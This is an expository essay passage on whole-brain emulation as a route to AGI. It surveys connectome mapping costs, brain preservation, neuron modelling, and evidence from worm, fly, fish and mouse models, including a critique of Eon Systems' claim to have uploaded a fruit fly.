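The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals, such as larval zebrafish, have brought this down to about $100. For mice, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the labour for proofreading at $400 per neuron and the price of hiring a service at $500–1,000.

The cost of mapping a connectome fell from $16,500 to $100 per neuron over nearly 40 years, a factor of 165. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. To reduce the total to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent, by another factor of nearly 10,000.

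Schons says that Wellcome's estimate made brain emulation seem absurd to him in 2023, but that he has since changed his mind. He gives his own cost estimates in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*.

| | Wellcome, mouse (2023) | Schons, mouse (2026) | Schons, human (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | Almost fully automatic | Almost fully automatic |
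| First connectome | $7–21 billion | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | About $100 billion |
| Each later one | Not given | Tens of millions | Tens of billions |
| Time to make it | Up to 17 years | About 5 years | Not given |

The estimated cost for a mouse brain fell mostly because of the assumption that software will do nearly all the proofreading. PATHFINDER makes that assumption reasonable, but $74 million of labour would still use up most of a $100 million budget. Imaging would also have to become cheaper, since Wellcome's figure for imaging alone is two to three times Schons's lowest total. Schons's higher figure, in the low hundreds of millions, seems more realistic.

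For the human brain, Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by about 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons. But microscopes have to scan the brain's whole volume, and a human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. At that ratio, if a mouse connectome costs $100–300 million, a human one would cost $240–720 billion. Buying microscopes and chemicals in bulk would lower this, so $100 billion could still turn out to be right. Schons also estimates that the first complete human emulation, including the connectome, would cost only tens of billions of dollars. The two estimates can't both be right, although he says an emulation could easily cost ten times more.

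Electron microscopy alone could account for the whole sum. If each microscope lasted five years, 190,000 microscope-years of imaging would require 38,000 microscopes. At $0.5–10 million each, plus about as much again for maintenance, they would cost $38–760 billion. Running such a microscope can cost $1,000–5,000 an hour today, and at those rates the total would be at least $1.7 trillion. Mapping a human connectome for much less than $100 billion therefore probably depends on expansion microscopy and on the fast, sharp microscope that doesn't yet exist.

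### Preserving the brain until someone can scan it

Scanning a human brain would take years, so the tissue would first have to be fixed to stop it from changing. A team could then cut and image it over any length of time. The human sample was a small piece of fresh tissue from epilepsy surgery. A whole brain is harder to preserve because fixative soaks through thick tissue slowly, and the middle would start to decay before the fixative reached it. The fixative therefore has to travel through the blood vessels while they are still open.

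Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines this kind of fixing with long-term cold storage. Aldehydes, a family of chemicals that includes formaldehyde, bind the proteins in place. Technicians then add an antifreeze to stop ice crystals from tearing the tissue, and cool the brain until it becomes a glassy solid. The process irreversibly kills the cells, but it should preserve the connections between them.

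The startup Nectome planned to chemically preserve the brains of people who hoped to be uploaded later, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. About 25 people, including OpenAI head Sam Altman, joined a waiting list with a refundable $10,000 deposit. The chemicals would have to enter the brain while the person was still alive, so co-founder Robert McIntyre compared the procedure to physician-assisted suicide. IBTimes UK found no confirmation that Nectome has ever provided the service, but it mentions a recent study in which scientists used a similar method to preserve mammal brains with their structure almost perfectly intact.

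That is encouraging for scanning because it suggests a stored brain could keep its wiring until microscopes improve. It is not evidence that anyone could read memories from such a brain. An AGI project also has less to lose than a Nectome customer, who would die hoping to wake up. If the first donor's brain had badly preserved patches, the project could use another.

### Why a living brain is so hard to scan

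A scanner that left the person alive would avoid all this, but the methods above all require dead tissue. Electron beams need very thin sections or an exposed surface inside a vacuum. Expansion requires chemicals that pull the cell's proteins apart. X-rays pass through a living head, but the dose needed for fine detail would be destructive. Even in frozen tissue, radiation damage is expected to limit resolution to about 10 nanometres.

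Light does relatively little damage to brain tissue, but the tissue scatters it, so microscopes can see only a millimetre or so into a living brain. A human brain is about 140 millimetres wide, so most of it is far too deep for them to image. Chemicals that make living tissue more transparent may help a little, but nobody has solved the problem of scattering in deeper regions.

Scanning a living brain is also difficult because some synapses change within minutes and the whole brain moves with every heartbeat and breath. To finish in a day, a scanner would have to record about 14 million billion voxels a second, roughly the combined rate of 70 million of the fastest electron microscopes, while tracking the moving tissue to within a few nanometres.

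These limits apply to known ways of looking into the brain from outside. They don't rule out a vast number of tiny sensors inside it, like the probes Eth hopes for, but nobody has shown how to fit enough of them in without damaging the tissue they are meant to measure.

### The result that would settle it

The most informative result would be a complete mouse connectome. One team would have to image the whole brain at 10 to 20 nanometres, trace it and proofread it. A second team would then have to retrace a random sample of neurons to measure how many connections were wrong. So far, every estimate for a whole mammalian brain extrapolates from a cubic millimetre or less. A finished mouse connectome would show whether lost sections and tracing errors stay rare over 500 cubic millimetres, and how much the work costs.

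The cost of a mouse connectome would matter as much as the map itself. If cost scales with brain volume, a $100 million mouse connectome implies a $240 billion human one, which only a few governments or companies could consider. For a human connectome to cost $10 billion, the same methods would have to map a mouse brain for about $4 million. The ten-cubic-millimetre projects should give an earlier indication. If they need nearly ten times as much human labour as one cubic millimetre did, automatic proofreading isn't working well enough.

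Mouse experiments can't show whether a whole human brain can be preserved well enough to trace. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by preserving a donated brain, cutting small samples from the surface and deep inside, and checking whether software can follow the axons as well as it does in fresh surgical tissue.

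## Turning a brain map into a working brain

A team with a complete human connectome would know which neurons connect to which, but it still couldn't run the brain. It would have to measure or infer at least four other things:

- how strongly each synapse acts on the receiving neuron;
- how each neuron responds to its inputs, including how much it takes to make the cell fire;
- which chemical signals reach a neuron without crossing a synapse;
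- the update rules by which all of this changes with activity.

Electron-microscope images give some idea of synaptic strength, because larger synapses tend to be stronger. But the images show very little of the receptors and ion channels (proteins that let charged atoms through the cell membrane) that determine how a neuron responds.

Experiments on the roundworm show that wiring alone can be misleading. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein fragments that can act for anything from seconds to hours. The worm has 300 neurons and more than 300 neuropeptides,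 and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor.

Wiring also varies between worms, despite their reputation for uniformity. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Either many of those connections hardly matter, or each worm's cell properties compensate for its wiring. If they compensate, a model that combined one worm's wiring with another's cell properties might work worse than either animal.

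### One neuron as an equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is the most common kind of spiking point neuron. In a simple version, the voltage V across the cell's membrane changes over time t as follows:

dV/dt = (E − V)/τ + Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ(t − dⱼ)

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, E, as charge leaks out of the cell. The second term adds up the inputs. Sⱼ is the series of spikes from neuron j, and each spike makes V jump by wⱼ after a delay of dⱼ. When V reaches a threshold, θ, the neuron fires. Its voltage then drops to a reset value, V₀, and stays there for a short refractory period, r.

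| Parameter | Meaning | What a wiring map shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| E | Voltage at rest | Nothing directly |
| τ | Time the voltage takes to return 63% of the way to rest | Very little |
| wⱼ | Jump in voltage caused by one spike from neuron j | Number and size of the synapses, and sometimes whether they excite or inhibit |
| dⱼ | Delay before the jump | Length and width of the axon, which allow an estimate |
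| θ | Voltage at which the neuron fires | Nothing directly |
| V₀ | Voltage just after a spike | Nothing directly |
| r | Time before the neuron can fire again | Nothing directly |

In this model, a neuron with 5,000 inputs has 5,000 values of w and 5,000 of d, plus the other five parameters. The model is close to the simplest spiking model in use.

Recording the neuron's activity doesn't necessarily reveal these values. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and a researcher records every spike from both. B fires when its voltage reaches 10 millivolts above rest, then resets to rest. For simplicity, the delay and refractory period are zero. A fires every 10 milliseconds, and two quite different models of B fit the recording.

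| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump from one spike of A (w) | 7 mV | 9 mV |
| Time constant (τ) | 20 ms | 5 ms |
| B's voltage above rest after A's first spike | 7 mV | 9 mV |
| Just before A's second spike | 4.2 mV | 1.2 mV |
| After A's second spike | 11.2 mV, so B fires | 10.2 mV, so B fires |
| If A fires every 20 ms instead | B fires on every third spike | B never fires |

In both models, B fires on every second spike from A. If A kept the same rhythm, the researcher could record for a year without learning which model was right, but would find out immediately by slowing A down.

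Some ambiguities are harder to remove. A third model with a threshold of 20 millivolts, a jump of 14 and the same time constant as Model 1 would match Model 1 exactly, whatever A did. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to stimulate B directly. A current that on its own would raise B's voltage by 12 millivolts would make Model 1 fire but not the third model.

This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to combine recordings with perturbations, such as switching chosen neurons on or off with light. Ambiguity between models that fit the same recordings does no harm if the models would behave alike in every situation the emulation will meet. But an emulation meant to be an AGI would constantly meet new situations, where those models can behave differently.

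### Why nobody can record a whole brain

Fitting every parameter directly would require spike-by-spike recordings of nearly every neuron, which no one has made in any animal. Researchers usually record large numbers of neurons with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein glows as calcium enters an active cell.

| Animal | Most that researchers have recorded at once, cell by cell | Main obstacle |
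|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 50% of neurons | The body keeps moving and bending |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Slow imaging, with the head held still |
| Adult fruit fly | Roughly the top third of the brain | Air-filled breathing tubes scatter light |
| Mouse | About 1 million neurons, or 1–2% | Light doesn't reach deep tissue |

The worm has the fewest neurons, but it isn't the easiest animal to image. About half of its neurons are in its head, where a microscope can follow them together, and the rest run along its body. According to Schons, the head of a crawling worm is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, and the body twists into loops that no current software can track.

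Schons says the best recordings cover half the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in freely moving worms. The second figure may be too low, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe a set of recordings from about 60 freely moving worms that covered some 150 head neurons, which is also half of a worm's neurons. Each session lasted only 16 minutes, though, and captured 1.7 images a second.

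Speed is as much of a problem as coverage. Most recordings of nearly the whole zebrafish brain capture about one image a second, but some of its neurons can fire 40 or 50 times in that second. Newer proteins that respond to voltage instead of calcium can show individual spikes. One team used them to record 25,000–33,000 zebrafish neurons more than 200 times a second, but reported data from only one fish.

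Recording all the neurons in larger brains is far beyond today's capacity. Schons estimates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. He says the best current methods record one million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which would be 20 million measurements a second. But he also gives the total as roughly one million, which would fit a rate of one or two images a second better. Depending on which total is right, recording a whole mouse brain would take 700 to 14,000 times today's capacity, and a human brain would take about 1,200 times more than a mouse brain.

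Better equipment is unlikely to close the gap for humans soon, so anyone building a human emulation would have to predict most of its parameters from a scan. Models of small animals are the best evidence on whether this is possible.

### Two attempts at a worm

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, tried to model the worm from its ion channels up to its behaviour. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's channels electrically, so the project had to use values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but its neurons send signals to the body without receiving any from the senses, and it can't yet follow a smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn.

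BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, does pass signals in both directions. It models 136 neurons, using 14 types of ion channel and dividing each neuron into compartments less than 2 micrometres long. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings of real ones and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. Software then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards a chemical attractant much as a real worm does.

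Zanichelli and colleagues report that the correlations between neurons in the network matched those in the recordings with a mean squared error of 0.076. A correlation measures how closely the activity of two neurons rises and falls together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The square root of 0.076 is about 0.28, so if two real neurons had a correlation of 0.5, the model might easily give 0.2 or 0.8. The software was also adjusting the model to match these same correlations, so the figure is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The software could also choose synaptic properties without strictly following the transmitters that the real neurons release, so the model may produce the right activity for the wrong reasons.

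BAAIWorm models cells in great detail, but it covers only 45% of the worm's neurons and one kind of behaviour, so it isn't a whole-brain emulation. Neither project includes neuropeptides, despite the evidence that they affect even fast signals in the worm.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each worm's next moments of activity. The best network could do so for up to about 20 seconds. The error fell by a factor of 1.57 each time the data doubled. If that continued, extending the prediction to 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take some 30 times as much data, from around 8,500 worms, and the resulting network would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

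Critics of emulation often point out that researchers have had a worm connectome for forty years and still haven't produced a working emulation of the worm. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record, so the failure may reflect missing data more than a flaw in the approach. This is a good defence of emulation in principle, but it is less help to anyone who wants to emulate a human, because a human brain is even harder to record.

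### What wiring can predict in a fly

The fruit-fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 has far simpler neurons than BAAIWorm and much better evidence behind it. All its neurons follow an equation much like the one above and share the same threshold, resting voltage and time constant. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain. It is positive or negative depending on which transmitter the sending cell releases, which software predicts from the microscope images.

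The team used the model to predict which neurons would respond to sugar or water, which ones, when activated, would make the fly extend its proboscis, and how sweet and bitter tastes would interact. They also predicted which neurons are involved in cleaning the antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions matched the results of experiments on real flies, which included switching neurons on and off with light.

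This is an impressive result for a model with almost no adjustable parameters, but the score can be misleading because many neurons have no effect on feeding. If 80 out of 100 neurons did nothing when activated, a model that always predicted "nothing" would score 80%. The correct predictions that a neuron would move the proboscis are more informative.

The model also leaves out most of what a fly's brain does. Its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model has no neuropeptides and does not learn. Schons compares it to a model of a bird flapping its wings in a constant wind. Eon's virtual fly has the same limits.

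Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found a way to set parameters without recording any neurons. They modelled 64 cell types in the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, using the measured wiring and giving all cells of the same type the same properties. This left 734 unknown parameters for a network of about 45,000 neurons. They then trained the network to detect movement in video clips, assuming that evolution had shaped the real circuit for a similar job.

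The trained models reproduced many findings from 26 earlier studies of real flies. For example, they correctly identified the cells that respond to movement in a particular direction. But 50 models trained with the same wiring didn't all reach the same solution. Some gave certain cells the wrong preferences, even though every model had learned to detect motion. The models that did the task better tended to match real neurons better, so knowing a circuit's function narrows down its parameters but doesn't fix them completely.

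Setting a training task requires understanding what the circuit does, which copying a brain was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers have a good idea of what a fly's motion detectors do, but they couldn't write a similar task for most parts of the human cortex.

Together, these results are the best evidence that wiring contains much of the information an emulation needs, but they come mainly from circuits that evolved to do the same job in every fly. Counting synapses may work less well in circuits that store what an individual has learned, because a synapse can strengthen without another forming beside it.

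### Predicting activity in a fish and a mouse

Results from larval zebrafish also support the value of wiring maps. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of one fish's brainstem that helps hold its eyes steady, then built a model with connection strengths based on synapse counts. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, even though the recordings used for comparison came from 20 other fish.

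ZAPBench (Lueckmann et al., 2025) is a broader test, in which a model predicts a zebrafish's brain activity from its earlier activity. It uses the two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons described earlier, taken at roughly one image a second. The fish's head was fixed, but electrodes picked up its attempts to swim, and the images around it moved in response. The nine visual tasks used patterns such as drifting stripes, moving dots and flashes of light. Researchers train the model on about 70% of the recording and test it on the rest, keeping one of the nine tasks out of training.

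One group trained a network directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain, without picking out individual neurons. It did better than models that worked neuron by neuron when both saw only a few seconds of past activity, and about as well when both saw a longer history. On the unseen task, the video network generalised better when predicting the next moment than when predicting further ahead. Training it first on two other fish didn't help, though Zanichelli and colleagues think one failed attempt is weak evidence about whether data from different animals can be combined.

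These early models don't use wiring. Once the same fish's connectome is ready, researchers should be able to train one model on the recording alone and another on both the recording and the wiring. If the wiring greatly improved predictions on the unseen task, that would be good evidence for emulation. If it made no difference, the map may lack something important, or one image a second may be too slow to show how the map helps.

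The MICrONS project has linked activity to wiring in the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex described earlier. The team recorded around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. They found that neurons which respond to similar features, such as edges at a particular angle, are more likely to connect than other neurons that are close enough to do so. This holds across layers of the cortex and between visual areas.

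In a related MICrONS study, researchers trained a neural network on brain activity from several mice, then adapted it to the mouse whose brain they had mapped. They could predict each neuron's anatomical type fairly well from the way the network represented that neuron's responses.

Both findings show that structure and function carry information about each other in a mammal. But an emulation has to predict each cell's activity from structure. A rule about which neurons are more likely to connect is an average over many pairs, so it can't give the strength of a single synapse. The next step is to use a neuron's wiring and shape alone to predict how it will respond, in a mouse whose activity wasn't in the model's training data.

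### Rules for learning

None of these models can learn from experience, because their synapses stay fixed during a run. Real synapses change on several timescales. A burst of spikes can make a synapse stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds. Other changes in strength develop over minutes or hours and can last much longer. Whole synapses also appear and disappear over days or weeks.

Neuroscientists have equations for some of this. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse from neuron A to neuron B strengthens if A fires just before B and weakens if A fires just after. For a gap of Δt between the two spikes, a common version is:

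- A fires first: w changes by +a₁e^(−Δt/τ₁)
- B fires first: w changes by −a₂e^(−Δt/τ₂)

If a₁ is 1% and τ₁ is 20 milliseconds, then a spike from A that comes 10 milliseconds before one from B strengthens the synapse by about 0.6%. With a gap of 40 milliseconds, the change is about 0.14%.

Rules like this come largely from laboratory preparations. Even if they hold in a living brain, small mistakes could build up. If a rule made a synapse 0.1% too strong each time two neurons fired together, nobody would notice in a short test, but after 1,000 repetitions the synapse would be 2.7 times as strong as it should be. Real brains have mechanisms that keep the strength of synapses within bounds, and a model would need to get those right as well.

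Scanning can't directly reveal the rules by which synapses change, because the methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy it. A scan might show that a synapse is large, but not when it grew or what would have made it shrink. Microscopes can follow synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but only a small number near the brain's surface, and without most of their molecular detail.

One way around this is to map many animals at different times after they learn the same thing, and compare the average map at each time. That could work quite well in worms, which are cheap and fairly uniform. In mammals, it would be hard to tell the effects of learning from other differences between their brains.

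The more direct way is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a known pattern, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. Each experiment gives one example of how a cell of a given type and state responds to given inputs. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. A rough estimate from 2026, made with an AI model's help, puts the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements, $5–10 billion for 100 million and $0.5–1 trillion for 10 billion.

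These figures cover only the measurements. The neurons would need one to three months to mature in each round of experiments, and a researcher would still have to show that cells in a dish follow the same rules as cells in a brain. Good update rules would also make some other errors less serious. An emulation with slightly wrong synaptic strengths might adjust by learning, as people do after a mild brain injury, but only if its update rules worked.

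### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

A large new project at Stanford University avoids these problems by modelling the brain from the outside. The university's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. When the student newspaper reported on the project on 11 November 2026, the team was still waiting for ethics board approval to recruit participants (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

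The participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember things and describe what they experienced, first in one kind of scanner and then in another. A powerful MRI machine tracks blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, but slowly. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, millisecond by millisecond, but can't locate their source as precisely. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten such rounds of experiments, each covering a new area of mental function.

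If the model works, it will predict what the scanners would show in a new situation, and perhaps how a treatment would change a patient's brain activity. It won't be an emulation, because nothing in the project measures individual neurons or their connections. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 neurons. If 1,000 of them fire, the MRI signal may look much the same whichever 1,000 they are. So the model can match the signal without any parts that correspond to those neurons.

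The project also has a more ambitious idea, called the super-resolution hypothesis. A model that has to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, might have to infer activity in finer detail than either scanner can record. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute suggests that the detail could rival that of invasive recordings. Adding different kinds of data rules out some wrong models, just as slowing neuron A down ruled out one model of neuron B. But 16,000 neurons leave far more possibilities open than two do. The team could test the idea by predicting what electrodes would record in surgical patients whose data it hadn't used. Even if those predictions were accurate, the team would know only the activity of some neurons, not the wiring and update rules that produce it.

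Other groups besides Stanford, including Meta and Neuralink, have released or started building large models of human or mouse brain activity this year, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it. As a route to AGI, such a model is closer to brain-like AI than to a copy of a brain. It might provide useful ideas or training data for ordinary AI systems, but more scans wouldn't gradually turn it into an emulation.

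### How a worm or a fly could show what detail is needed

The worm is probably the only common laboratory animal for which researchers could build and compare models at every plausible level of detail. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed working out how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. With 300 neurons, there are 89,700 possible pairs of one neuron to activate and another to watch, and Randi and colleagues have measured about a quarter of that number.

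A decisive experiment would also need to map the wiring and important molecules of the same worms, and then hold some worms back. For each worm held back, the team would build several models from its map alone:

1. point neurons with the measured wiring;
2. the same, with different properties for each type of cell;
3. the same, with neuropeptides and other chemical signals added;
4. neurons with many compartments and individual ion channels.

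Each model would predict how the worm's neurons respond when researchers activate new combinations of them, and how the worm behaves after learning to avoid a smell. The simplest model whose errors are no larger than the difference between two tests of the same worm would show how much detail is enough.

Researchers must build the model from the map alone, because nobody will have recordings of most neurons in a human brain. A worm model that passed a test only after researchers had tuned it to each worm's activity would be no use for copying a person.

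If the first model passed, a human project could concentrate on wiring. If only the third passed, the project would have to read many more molecules from every piece of tissue, which would slow the scan. If all four failed, the measurements would be missing something important, and scanning a human brain would be premature.

Results from a worm could still be misleading about people. Most of a worm's neurons seem to use gradually varying signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on chemicals outside its synapses, so studying it might overstate how much chemistry matters in mammals. A fly would be a better guide to spiking neurons.

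Flies also allow a simple test of whether a brain map captures differences between individuals. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as whether they prefer to turn left or right. A team could measure the preferences of 20 flies, map their brains, and ask modellers who had seen only the maps to predict each fly's preference. Guessing would get about ten right, and the chance of getting 18 or more by luck is about 1 in 5,000. At $100 per neuron, mapping each fly would cost around $14 million, so the team would probably have to wait for cheaper proofreading or map only the part of the brain that controls turning.

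## Giving an emulated brain a virtual or robot body

An emulated brain can't see a question or answer it until its builders give it the equivalent of senses and muscles.

Each human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so software would have to turn a camera image into about a million streams of spikes for each eye. If the scan left out the eyes, the software would also have to reproduce the retina's processing. Much of the control of movement happens in the spinal cord, where roughly 200 million neurons produce reflexes and help generate the rhythm of walking. A team could scan the cord along with the brain or write software to replace it.

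The body also affects the brain chemically. When someone hasn't eaten for hours, the stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, cells in the hypothalamus respond, and the person gets hungry. A virtual body could track the levels of such hormones, but builders who only wanted an AGI might hold them at the values of a rested, well-fed adult. That could impair the emulation's memory if it needed something like sleep to store what it had learned.

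### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think intelligence can't develop without a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from the 1980s onwards that it grows out of sensing and acting in the world, and that reasoning with symbols comes much later. A well-known 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports part of this. They linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a carriage. Both saw much the same things, but the passengers didn't reach out a paw as a surface approached, and learned to do so only after they had moved around freely.

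The experiment is about how a brain develops, but an emulated adult brain would already have developed in a body. People with locked-in syndrome, who can often move only their eyes, can still reason, and some have written books. The argument applies much more strongly to an immature brain raised in a computer. It is also weaker as a claim about intelligence in general now that language models can do so much after training mostly on text, although they learned from the writing of people who had bodies.

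An adult brain might still work badly without a body. In the 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid students to lie in a quiet room with their sight and touch restricted, and many soon had trouble concentrating and began to hallucinate.

A simulated body could probably prevent this. The brain contacts the world only through nerve signals and chemicals, so if the simulation gets these right, the brain's neurons should respond to a software arm as they would to a real one. Touch is the hardest sense to get right because the simulation has to calculate how skin deforms against every object. But people cope with thick gloves, artificial limbs and video games, so an emulation could probably get used to a crude body, provided its update rules worked well enough for it to learn.

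### The Eon fly

The best-known attempt to put a copied brain in a body is the virtual fruit fly from Eon Systems, a startup that plans to emulate a mouse next. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of the fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning itself and then eating banana, alongside a display of flickering neurons. A couple of days later the chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he also called it "a real uploaded animal" and said Eon took seriously the possibility that it had experiences.

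Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. For example, dust collects on the fly's antennae.
2. Software activates the sensory neurons that would respond in a real fly.
3. The brain model, which is essentially the one Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, runs for 15 milliseconds.
4. Software reads a few hand-picked output neurons. One sets the walking speed, two control steering, and others start grooming or feeding.
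5. Controllers that already know how to walk and groom turn these commands into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

The body is NeuroMechFly, which researchers at the Swiss university EPFL built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints and runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates physical forces and contact. A second version, from 2024, added sight and smell.

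Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Its simulated fly has no ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn these commands into coordinated steps in a real fly. Hunger and hormones are also largely missing, so the simulated fly cannot lose interest in food after eating.

Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each event would excite the sensory neurons and how far each output neuron would turn the fly. They call some of the visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. They also say that a 15-millisecond step may be too long for some behaviour. A fly's wings beat about three times in that period.

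The company compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a lot about the car without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it implies that the copied brain at most directs the body, and the video mainly shows the body at work.

### The objection and Eon's reply

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter *Preserving Hope*, argues that a short script could replace the connectome by making the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the body's controllers produce the fly-like movements. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown the body navigating a virtual world without a connectome.

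Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that such a body can hide a bad brain model. If the brain sends a badly timed signal, the controllers may still turn it into a neat step. The virtual world may also be so simple that the fly only ever has one sensible thing to do. The foundation wants researchers to judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a real fly's, including those that track which way the fly is facing, because an emulated fly could reach the banana without matching them.

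Andregg replied that uploading isn't all or nothing but has "different levels". The *Preserving Hope* essay answers that, if so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is any brain model that uses real wiring. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, was more cautious. He said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

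Andregg is right that a copy can be more or less complete, but a useful scale would measure how much of the fly's behaviour comes from the copied brain, and we can't tell that from his company's video. Eon also didn't show that its fly kept any habit or memory of the fly whose brain supplied the wiring, as an upload would. Eon's own post is much more careful than the claim on X. In it, the company says the work doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

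### Trying the wrong wiring

Replacing the connectome with a wrong one is a good way to test how much it contributes. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington did this by building a "digital sphinx" with the connectome of a roundworm and the body of a fly. An artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked. So when researchers train the link between brain and body, walking is poor evidence that the emulated brain is accurate.

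The right wiring may still help. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained several networks to control a virtual fly. On the hardest turning task, a network with the real fly wiring was off course by 8.3 degrees on average, compared with 13.9 degrees for an ordinary artificial network and 13.6 degrees for one with shuffled wiring, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but got different partners. The real wiring therefore improved steering, but the other two networks also learned the task.

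Training makes such results hard to interpret, because it can compensate for bad wiring. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used no training in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They took a newer connectome that covers a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the settings of Shiu's model, and put the result in NeuroMechFly. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour. They reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with shuffled wiring. When the researchers replayed the same leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, with the senses off, the flies reached only 2%.

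This looks like strong evidence for the wiring, but the fly's brain doesn't calculate which way to turn. A rule written by the researchers does that, roughly as follows:

turn towards the left = V × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

The brain model supplies only a valence, V, which is positive if the fly should approach the smell and negative if it should avoid it. V was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with shuffled wiring, so the fly with shuffled wiring turned about 13 times less sharply for the same difference in odour. Minnick and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

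Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and tested the rule directly.

| Test | Sources reached, real wiring | Sources reached, shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment by Minnick and colleagues | 30.3 of 32 | 5.8 of 32 |
| Rebuilt by Muñoz Arias | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| Rebuilt, with V fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 |
| Rebuilt, with the turning rule off | 1.9 | Not given |

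Once V was fixed, shuffling the wiring made almost no difference, and a fly without the brain regions that produce V did slightly better, at 24.8, than flies with either the real or the shuffled wiring. Without the rule, the real wiring did no better than random wandering. The rebuild isn't exact, since Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description and his intact fly found fewer sources than the original. But the comparison leaves little doubt that the navigation came from the rule.

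V is still a real result because it comes from several layers of measured wiring. Minnick and colleagues also allowed some of the synapses that help set V to weaken when the fly received a punishment signal with an odour. V fell to −0.33 and the fly turned away from the smell. In the network as mapped, however, punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, so the fly hadn't learned to connect the two. It learned the connection only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

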